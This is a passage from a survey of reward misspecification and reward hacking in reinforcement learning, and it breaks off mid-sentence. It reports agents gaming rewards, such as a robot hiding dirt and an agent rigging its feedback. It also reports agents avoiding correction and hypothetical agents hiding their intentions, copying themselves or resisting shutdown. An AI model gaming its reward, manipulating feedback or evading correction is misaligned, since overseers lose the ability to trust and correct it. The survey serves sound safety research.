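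Kinds of capability other than size also mattered. In the traffic task, when the agent could control its acceleration more precisely, its proxy return stayed about the same but its true return fell. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy and true rewards rose together early in training, and then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising.

In most of the nine cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a high correlation does not make a proxy safe. The sudden falls are also a problem for a designer who tests a small model first, because the small model's results may contain no sign of what a larger one will do.

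Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt invented the proxies, so five failures out of nine are weak evidence of how often real rewards fail. The harmless cases are also evidence against the idea that a wrong reward always does more harm as agents become more competent. In Riverraid, agents penalised for shooting learned to fly better and survive longer, which earned them more points in the actual game.

### Means rewarded as ends

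To speed up learning, designers often reward steps towards the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a world with only three states to show how badly this can turn out.

The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

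With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, for example, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer knows that the agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and so gives that state a reward of M/20 = 5 instead of −1. Under this proxy reward, an agent that keeps visiting the goal collects about 1.03 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state collects 5. The true reward for staying there is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

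A much smaller mistake can be enough. Marklund and colleagues consider proxies that, apart from scale and a constant, have the form

(1 − β)r + βV*

Here r is the true reward of a state, and V* is the state's value under the best policy, including later rewards. The paper proves that for any fixed β above zero, the best policy for the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough.

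The proof covers only this three-state world. The mistake is so harmful there because the agent cannot return to the goal often and can easily remain in a state that leads to the goal but is worth little in itself. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in an experiment that Borja Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018, in which an agent played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward learned from human feedback. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game, whereas the agent kept receiving the learned reward for standing on the top rung.

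People can cause this mistake without noticing. Someone who compares two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. A standard method of learning a reward from such choices assumes that they reflect only the rewards within each clip. Using a simple model of these choices, Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns V* plus a constant instead of r when people compare single steps and the data is unlimited.

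Internal rewards such as those Singh and colleagues found also reward means to an end, but the outer loop has tested the effects of those rewards on one particular learner. The test no longer applies once the learner improves, as with the height bonus in Acrobot.

### A robot that hides the dirt

Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it avoids the problem of means and ends but also preserves any mistake already in the reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives an example in a world of 25 squares, where a robot has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt. The robot can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to a bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug.

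The true reward counts the patches of dirt that reach the bin. The proxy uses a cheap sensor to count the squares that do not look dirty, up to a maximum of 24. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covers all the dirt it finds scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0.0 on the true reward. The policy that takes dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and 3.6, so the proxy scores of the two policies are almost the same.

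Osei then trained a neural-network Q-learner on the sensor's signal in a single layout. Random exploration didn't find either way of removing dirt from the sensor's view in a reasonable time, so Osei added a shaping bonus for approaching dirt, or for approaching the bin while carrying some. The trained robot reached 23 on the sensor and delivered no dirt to the bin.

This robot scores no better on the true reward than one that learned nothing. It is arguably more dangerous to rely on, because its sensor registers an almost clean floor. The shaping that helped it learn to hide the dirt was correct in Ng and colleagues' sense.

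### What a designed reward inherits

When the given reward is wrong and is also used to score the candidate rewards, the best candidate is still never worse than the given reward, but only as measured by the given return. The search does not use the true return, which may rise, fall or stay the same. The guarantee extends to the true return only if the given reward and the true objective rank all the policies learned under the candidate rewards in the same order. This condition is easier to meet than agreement on every possible policy. But reward design is meant to lead the learner to policies it could not otherwise reach, so a successful search also makes disagreement more likely to matter.

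The numbers in this example are invented. A designer wants a courier robot to deliver parcels, and rewards it each time it passes through a depot gate. The robot is a weak learner, and the outer loop can choose among three rewards.

| Agent reward | What the robot learns to do | Given score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The given reward | Wanders about and sometimes delivers a parcel | 0.4 | 0.4 |
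| R1 | Delivers parcels | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| R2 | Loops through one gate without delivering anything | 1.5 | 0 |

A search that selects by the given score picks R2, which almost quadruples the given score but lowers the true score from 0.4 to 0. A much stronger learner would have found the loop with the given reward alone. The weak learner missed it because it optimised the given reward poorly, and better reward design removed that accidental protection.

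Now suppose the designer audits some deliveries, and gives the audited true score a share w of the selection score:

selection score = (1 − w) × given score + w × true score

R1 scores 1 for any w, and R2 scores 1.5(1 − w), so R1 scores higher once w is above 1/3. The designer can therefore keep part of the wrong measure, but how much depends on how high the loop scores on it. If the loop's given score is g, R1 scores higher only when w is above 1 − 1/g. That threshold is 2/3 for a loop that scores 3 and 0.9 for one that scores 10. A value of w that was high enough against one search may be too low against a better search that finds a higher-scoring loop.

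A similar calculation applies to language models trained on human preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward for an output as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q measures whether the output is really acceptable, s is an irrelevant feature that people happened to favour, and α is between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

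For example, an acceptable output (q = 1, s = 0) and an unacceptable one (q = 0, s = 1) might start out equally likely. If α is 0.4, training with λ = 0.1 makes the unacceptable output about 7 times as likely as the acceptable one, and training with λ = 0.02 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. If α were above 0.5, stronger optimisation (a smaller λ) would favour the acceptable output instead.

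*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues more generally that weakness can be protective. The argument applies when an objective scores outcomes, not the actions that led to them, and most of the outcomes a powerful agent could bring about are much worse than the present. Under these conditions, a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world does little harm. For example, a coding agent that maintained the software of an electricity grid by acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a disaster.

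An agent that understands its environment and maximises a fixed, slightly wrong objective is much more dangerous. Under the paper's conditions, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about the true objective to avoid catastrophe. The designer can instead limit the agent's capability, which, done by the right amount, both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

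The proof assumes an agent that finds the best policy for its objective, so it does not show at what level of capability the danger begins. It does help explain what reward design can achieve. An outer loop that selects by the given reward makes the learner more capable without adding information about what the designer wants.

### When the search has better information

Reward design can correct a wrong objective if the selection score contains information about the true objective that the given reward lacks. In the courier example, the audit provides that information. In the robot tasks of Chang and colleagues, the inner learner never observes the task's success measure. If that measure is closer to the true objective than the rewards the learner trains on, the search can use it to reject a reward that leads to useless behaviour.

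The information can also come from a designer who has seen what goes wrong. Osei repaired the cleaning robot by adding a penalty each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has either reached the bin or incurred one of these penalties, so

rise in sensor reading = patches delivered + number of penalties

The penalty therefore measures the gap between the proxy and the true reward exactly, although the robot never receives the true reward. An exact penalty was possible only because Osei built the world and knew every way to cheat in it. The published check of this equation counts two patches for the original robot, but a sensor reading of 23 implies three. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. It also had 20 demonstrations of cleaning without cheating, and more training, so the penalty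 may not be the only reason its behaviour changed.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's preferences to correct proxy reward functions, including in environments from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's work.

An outer loop can reduce reward hacking even without instructions to do so. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the outer loop rewrites an entire AI research agent and keeps the versions with the best grades. The researchers deliberately used different signals for the agent's own work and for selecting between agents. They then tested three successive agents on writing fast programs for graphics processors, a kind of task that was not used in the selection.

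The original agent hacked its reward on 55 percent of the 38 test cases, an intermediate version on 39 percent and a later version on 32 percent. A version designed by people hacked its reward on 39 percent. Reward hacking fell as the agents became more capable, whereas Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt usually saw it rise. But the difference between the later version and the human-designed one is about three test cases. The researchers could not identify which changes to the agent caused the improvement, so the separation of the two signals is only one possible explanation.

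### Rewards steered by users

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal for correcting a wrong reward during an agent's life. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, now has a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to build superintelligence using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years. They argue that a human expert who rates an agent's actions in advance limits what it can discover, because the agent gets no credit for a good idea that the expert fails to appreciate. They would rather use *grounded* rewards, which measure what actually happens, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. A single measurement of this kind would be a poor objective for a general assistant, so they propose a reward that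 changes:

1. A neural network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and turns them into a single reward.
2. The user names a goal. For "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
3. The agent learns to maximise that combination.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton describe human feedback as the agent's overall objective, which the agent maximises by constructing an intrinsic reward, and cite a 2004 paper by Chentanez, Barto and Singh. Their proposal is thus close to the optimal reward problem, with user feedback as the selection score. It also meets the condition for correcting a wrong objective, at least at first, because a user can report exhaustion, which the step counter does not measure.

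Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent that maximises paperclip production. Its reward would change in response to signs of human concern before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and accept that the approach offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

A theoretical result gives some support to revising a reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the agent can keep increasing the things its reward includes by taking resources from the rest. Under certain conditions, this eventually makes the person's situation arbitrarily bad. The person can do better by updating the reward as they go, but the model assumes that they remain free to do so.

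Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, doubts that people would remain free to do so. He makes three main objections in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

Correcting an agent's reward after it misbehaves may come too late. Developers now train an agent, watch what it does, and, if they dislike the result, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works well and expects it to keep working for a while. But an agent that plans well enough will treat possible correction as another obstacle to plan around, and may hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere before anyone intervenes, which a later change to its reward cannot undo.

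The agent may also game the feedback. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on the user's approval, the agent can pressure the user into approving, which is a form of reward tampering. Byrnes answers the footnote the same way, because an agent whose only objective is human feedback still has an incentive to game it.

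Finally, Byrnes questions whether the search could find a good reward at all. He imagines that the adjustable network can choose any weighting of 100 measurements. If a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every weighting, no way of choosing between them would make it safe. He says that Silver and Sutton's description is vague and admits that he may have misread it.

The last objection is the broadest and has the least support. In the courier example, an accurate selection score could find a good candidate because there was one to find. Byrnes argues from examples that no such candidate exists for a very capable agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion, but only under its own assumptions and for fixed objectives. Some combinations of measurements may work well for learners of moderate ability.

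The objection about feedback is harder to answer, and it applies to weaker agents too. Suppose the courier's designer gives the audit half of the selection score, which is above the one-third threshold. If the looping robot can mislead the auditor into scoring it 0.6 instead of 0, its total becomes 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05, and the search chooses the loop again. Silver and Sutton's proposal needs feedback that still reflects what users want while the agent learns to influence it, and they do not explain how to obtain such feedback. Neither they nor Byrnes offer experiments with adaptive rewards to support their case.

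## Agents that treat the given reward as evidence

An agent can take its given reward literally, or it can treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants. An agent that treats it as evidence infers its own reward, which may differ from the given one where the designer probably made a mistake. To find likely mistakes, the agent needs to know something about how the designer chose the reward, or to get further feedback on its behaviour.

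### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She designs its reward with dirt and grass in mind. Once in use, the robot comes across lava, which she never considered, so the value her reward gives lava is arbitrary.

The optimal reward problem assumes that the learner is limited and the designer knows the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer is also limited and can make mistakes. They assume the designer's reward produces roughly the right behaviour in the environment it was designed for, but may be wrong in any other.

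The reward for a route is w · φ, where φ lists totals such as the number of steps and grass squares, and w lists their weights. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w the true weights and M the training world. φ(w̃) is the average list of totals for a robot that pursues w̃ in M. The probability that Alice would write w̃ is

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w · φ(w̃))

Alice is therefore more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour is good by her true standard. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's beliefs about the true weights:

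P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_v exp(β w · φ(v))

The sum covers every reward v that Alice could have written. Without Z(w), the robot would favour true rewards that give a high score to any behaviour at all.

For example, suppose that each step lowers the true score by 1 and that Alice could have written only two rewards. The first makes the robot cross three grass squares in 4 steps, and the second makes it go round the grass in 6. Alice writes the second. If each grass square also lowers the true score by 1, going round scores −6 and crossing scores −7, so with β = 1 the probability that she writes the second reward is 0.73. If grass has no effect on the true score, going round scores −6 and crossing scores −4, and the probability is 0.12. A robot that initially considered both cases equally likely now assigns probability 0.86 to grass lowering the score.

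Neither route crosses lava, so the value of lava doesn't affect any of these numbers. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore don't change, even if Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of these rewards or use a shortcut from inverse reinforcement learning. In the shortcut, the robot works out how it would behave in the training world under Alice's reward, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

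### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The robot also has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or 10. The direct route takes 4 steps, 2 of them on lava, and a detour around the lava takes 8. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximised expected reward would take the shorter route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights w₁, w₂, … from the robot's beliefs, and choose the route ξ with the best worst-case score:

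ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i w_i · φ(ξ)

At worst, the direct route scores −24 and the detour −8, so the robot takes the detour. In practice, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, probably because a small sample may not contain one set of weights that is bad for every kind of terrain.

*Inverse Reward Design* tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, with no lava, but lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed during training. In the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally.

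A harder version removed the terrain indicators and gave the robot 50 raw measurements per square. The designer's reward was a linear formula fitted to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava, although it had no category for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into one of the three known terrains. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the robot that took the reward literally. The robot that used inverse reward design had a harder inference to make because the designer's reward was no longer a linear function of the raw measurements.

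This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and their experiments used only linear rewards in small worlds.

A more basic limit is that inverse reward design assumes the given reward works in the training world, which was not true in CoastRunners. If the training world is the race itself, the game score leads the agent to circle in the lagoon, and inverse reward design would treat that circling as roughly what the designer wanted.

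*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains an agent to do well in the worst case, but assumes that the true reward can be any function that has a certain correlation with the given one. This takes account of the finding by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that even a strongly correlated proxy can be harmful. Someone still has to decide how strong a correlation to assume.

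### Repairing a reward with comparisons

If the given reward fails even in training, the agent needs evidence about its actual behaviour. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keeps the given reward and learns a correction g from comparisons:

agent reward = given reward + g

Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current agent reward.
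2. Run this policy and a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations, and ask which of two runs is better, for many pairs of runs.
3. Fit g to all the answers so far, and start the next round with the new reward.

If a person prefers run A to run B but the reward ranks B higher, the correction could raise A or lower B. PBRR is biased towards lowering B, because reward hacking usually exploits behaviour that the reward overvalues. It fits g by minimising

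preference error + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)²

The λ₁ average penalises any change to the given reward on pairs it already ranks correctly. The λ₂ average penalises changes to the preferred run's reward in pairs that the given reward ranks wrongly. Both penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, so PBRR can still raise a reward that was too low.

An invented example shows why this matters. An agent has four options, and the reference policy always picks C.

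| Option | Given reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

The agent starts with A, and a person prefers C to A. PBRR lowers A's reward below 3, so the agent next tries B, which is the best option. If PBRR had instead raised C's reward above 9, the agent would have copied the reference policy and never tried B.

PBRR can also stop too early. If D were really worth 10, the agent would still settle on B, because the person prefers B to C and the given reward already ranks B above C. Under strong assumptions, including error-free answers, the researchers prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but not that it is the best policy.

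The experiments tested PBRR on Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, and on a grid world where an agent has to water tomatoes. In the grid world, the given reward also credits the agent for standing on a sprinkler square that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The main alternative was to learn a whole reward from comparisons, without using the given one.

| Task | Comparisons in two rounds | PBRR compared with learning from scratch, after two rounds |
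|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 722 | Much better |
| Insulin | 3,042 | Much better |
| Pandemic | 12,482 | Much better |
| Traffic | 722 | About the same |

With nine runs per method, PBRR significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic. Once the comparisons had begun, no alternative significantly outperformed PBRR on any task.

In the tomato world, learning the reward from scratch still went wrong after 1,800 comparisons. Runs that visited more tomatoes always won the comparisons, so the learned reward gave the agent credit for being on a tomato square, and the agent stayed on one. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. This resembles the mistake that Marklund and colleagues describe, in which a learned reward assigns value to a means as if it were an end.

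The quality of the reference policy mattered little, and even a random one worked about as well. But the given reward has to contain some useful information. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network in the tomato world, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the repaired reward still contained errors the agent could exploit.

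A simulated judge made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random error. Real people would have to judge thousands of pairs of complete runs. Doubling the randomness of the simulated answers reduced performance in the tomato world.

### Discounting doubtful rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* leaves the given reward in place but makes the agent wary of actions whose value is uncertain. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value and also receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. It then scores each action by

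J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average estimated value, σ_m is the spread of the five estimates and σ_h is the spread of the annotators' ratings. The experiments used λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5. An action with μ = 8 and both spreads equal to 1 scores 2.7, while one with μ = 5 and both spreads equal to 0.1 scores 4.2, so the agent picks the second.

The formula works badly for negative values. If the two averages were −8 and −5, the scores would be −2.7 and −4.2, and the agent would pick the action that is both worse and less certain. The paper's proof that more uncertainty lowers the score applies only when μ is positive.

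The main tests used grid worlds with a goal worth 10 and traps that appeared to be worth 4 but were harmful. On a 10 × 10 grid, a standard deep Q-learner visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with 274 times for the agent that discounted uncertain rewards. Another table lists 141 and 10 visits for the same grid size, with no explanation for the discrepancy between the tables.

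It is also unclear whether the agent learned the task. In the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, better than the ordinary learner's −19.8, but an agent that wandered for all 40 steps, losing 0.1 per step, would also score −4.0. However, the agent's reported return of 9.1 on the given reward suggests that it reached the goal.

The annotators made the traps easier to detect than they would normally be. All three gave ratings centred on the true reward, but one gave much noisier ratings at traps than elsewhere, so their disagreement showed which places to avoid. Without this disagreement, the agent still did fairly well, visiting traps 4 times, compared with 16 for the ordinary learner and almost none for the full method.

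In two simulated walking tasks, the method kept returns close to those of a reference policy that had been penalised for jerky movement, while standard learners got much higher returns on one of the tasks. The paper treats these higher returns as a sign that the learners exploited the reward, but a high return alone doesn't show that a robot is walking badly.

The method assumes that a reward is most wrong where the estimates or annotators disagree, so it fails when they agree closely on a wrong value. In CoastRunners, the points for hitting a target were never in doubt, so an agent that had circled the lagoon many times would have had little reason to discount them.

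### Continuing after the caregiver leaves

An agent may also need to construct a reward because the person who supplied one is no longer there. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) uses this situation to model how children keep the values they learned from their parents. In the experiment, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square, and it loses 0.045 for each move forward.

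The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary learner soon stops reaching the green square, because moving forward now brings a penalty and no reward. While the caregiver is present, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent trains a neural network to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver leaves, the agent learns from the network's predictions and continues to reach the square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed.

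The learned reward also helped in new situations. After training with one obstacle, agents practised on grids with five, using only their internal reward. They did significantly better than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and about as well as agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards.

These results depend on how well the network has learned the caregiver's reward. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward went up after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the network wrongly rewarded. The caregiver's reward was correct throughout, so the agent had created its own misspecified reward, and the caregiver was no longer there to correct it. Unlike a robot that uses inverse reward design, this agent has a single estimate of the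 reward and no measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

### Agents that steer what they learn

An agent that learns its reward while trying to maximise it may prefer to learn a reward that is easy to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother.

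Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that limit this kind of steering. A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the correct reward R is a fact about the environment μ, and the agent's history h only provides evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

A process is **unriggable** if no policy can change the reward that the agent expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. The child's beliefs about the parents determine which properties hold:

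| What the child believes | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | No | No |

With independent coin tosses, the child expects an even mix of the two goals whichever parent it asks. But if the parents disagree, the goal still depends on which parent the child asks, not on the environment alone.

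Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process may still be influenceable, but if the set of possible environments is large enough, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same expected rewards. This matching process can be strange. For the independent coin tosses, it gives the child 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both parents say "banker".

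An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

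With a riggable process, an agent may accept a guaranteed loss. If the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right, it still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point available from medicine. Armstrong and colleagues also trained Q-learners in a grid world version of the example, where the agent loses 0.1 points with each move. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either. It stayed undecided and went straight to the banker's money, earning 4.9 under its own mixed reward but −0.1 under the correct one.

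This objection applies to the extent that the agent can affect the evidence. In basic inverse reward design, the designer writes the reward before the robot acts in the new world, so the robot's actions there cannot change the evidence. PBRR trains each policy on a fixed reward and changes the reward only between rounds, so the policy gains nothing within a round by influencing later answers. The risk is greater for an agent like the one Silver and Sutton propose, which would act for months or years while its users' feedback changed its reward.

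To prevent tampering, Armstrong and colleagues base the reward on what would have happened without the agent. An agent that has to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. Tampering with the envelope gains it nothing if it instead has to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on. In the grid world, an agent with a goal of this kind went for the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

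The designer would have to define this hypothetical situation precisely in advance and would lose flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Protecting the reward from the agent's influence therefore makes it harder for people to correct.

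## Rewards that the agent can fill by itself

Writing the reward in the envelope is an example of reward tampering, also called wireheading, in which an agent raises its reward by acting on the process that produces it. The CoastRunners boat did not tamper with its reward, because it earned points by hitting targets under the game's usual scoring rather than by altering the score counter.

### Changing the reward function or its input

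*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with the *reward function* if it changes the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that people use to update that program. Rats in a 1954 experiment did something similar when they pressed a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of their own brains, and forgot to eat and sleep. An agent tampers with the *input* if it gives the unchanged program false information. A self-driving car rewarded for arriving might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

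Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use one model for tampering, faulty sensors and badly written rewards:

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

The function C_s converts the true reward in state s into the reward the agent observes. Suppose a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward of 1. C_s turns every true reward into 1 when the robot is in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged everywhere else.

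If the corruption C_s could be any function, no agent could learn the true reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any world with true reward R and corruption C, there is a second world with true reward 1 − R, whose corruption turns 1 − R back into R and then applies C. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its average true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so an agent that averages 0.9 in one world averages 0.1 in the other. The robot might avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one.

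An agent that treats the observed reward as evidence of the true one, as inverse reward design does, can still settle for a corrupt reward. Everitt and colleagues place such an agent in an easy world, where it can go anywhere, stay anywhere and knows that at most two states are corrupt. It explores, then settles in the state that seems best. If that state is corrupt, the agent has no way to find out, because it learns about each state's reward only while it is there. If the world has 100 states, the agent can end up with an average true reward of 0.01 when 1 was available.

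It helps if the agent can learn how good a state is from other states. The robot could go to the kitchen and ask a person there whether it should stand in the shower. If at most q states give false information, and the agent can learn about the shower from more than 2q states, a majority vote among those states will be correct.

Another option is to optimise less aggressively. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. If high rewards are common and at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, its average true reward is at most about 0.06 below the best possible. This protection depends on corrupt states being rare among those with high observed rewards.

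Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the agent's actions. For each outcome, their agent predicts both the reward its sensor will report and the reward the designer's real preferences would produce, given what the agent has learned about them. A chess agent, for example, might consider rewiring its sensor to report a win whatever happens on the board. It would be certain that the sensor will report a win, but much less certain that the designer would call the position a win. The agent may take only actions after which the two predictions agree, which removes the incentive to rewire the sensor. The designer has to make sure that the predictions also agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably.

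### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent that expects to change its reward function could judge the change by either the new function or the one it has now. A standard agent at time k chooses actions to maximise

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over future times t

Here S_t is the state at time t, and Θ_t stands for the settings of the reward function at that time. The agent gains by changing those settings to something easier to satisfy. The alternative is to maximise

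Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

This agent judges every future state by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function to give higher rewards later. Everitt and colleagues (2021) credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber.

One example is a grid world where the user wants diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area. The reward function wrongly favours rocks at first, but the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

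| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its current reward, taking into account that a new reward would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| By its current reward, as if that reward would never change | Does not avoid the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds |

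The agent that collects only rocks prevents people from correcting its reward function, though it does not change the function to give higher rewards. It foresees that a corrected version of itself would remove the rocks, which is bad according to its current reward function. The agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no reason to seek or avoid them, so people can still correct it. It also will not protect the function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may ignore such changes without any special design.

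These results hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and rewards depend only on the state of the world. The principle also does not prevent input tampering. To prevent it, Everitt and colleagues propose calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its sensors, so that a picture of a diamond taped over the camera produces no reward if the agent knows it is a picture. The reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Even with both protections, the designer still has to specify a good reward.

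*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the principle into a practical method. When a reward differs from the agent's prediction, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both copies by its current estimates of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

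In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents using this method did about as well on the true objective as agents that learned from the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the faulty reward. But an agent's current estimates are a useful standard only if they are roughly right, so each agent began with experience that contained no exploits. For the grid worlds, the researchers obtained this experience by building versions without the exploit, so they had to know what the exploit was. For the robot tasks, random behaviour was enough because it was unlikely to trigger the exploit.

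### A reward with a ceiling

Most of this theory concerns what an agent has an incentive to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that tampering is the rational choice for any sufficiently capable agent that maximises reward, and that such an agent would also try to stop people from switching it off.

One proposed way to weaken the incentive is to limit how much the agent can gain. Homeostatic reward has such a limit. The agent earns it by relieving needs, like hunger, that build up over time. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests whether the limit makes such a reward safe.

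The agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. Seeing a new view reduces the need to explore by 0.1. Picking something up, or opening or closing a door, reduces the corresponding need to 0. The overall drive D is the sum of the squares, and the reward is the fall in drive:

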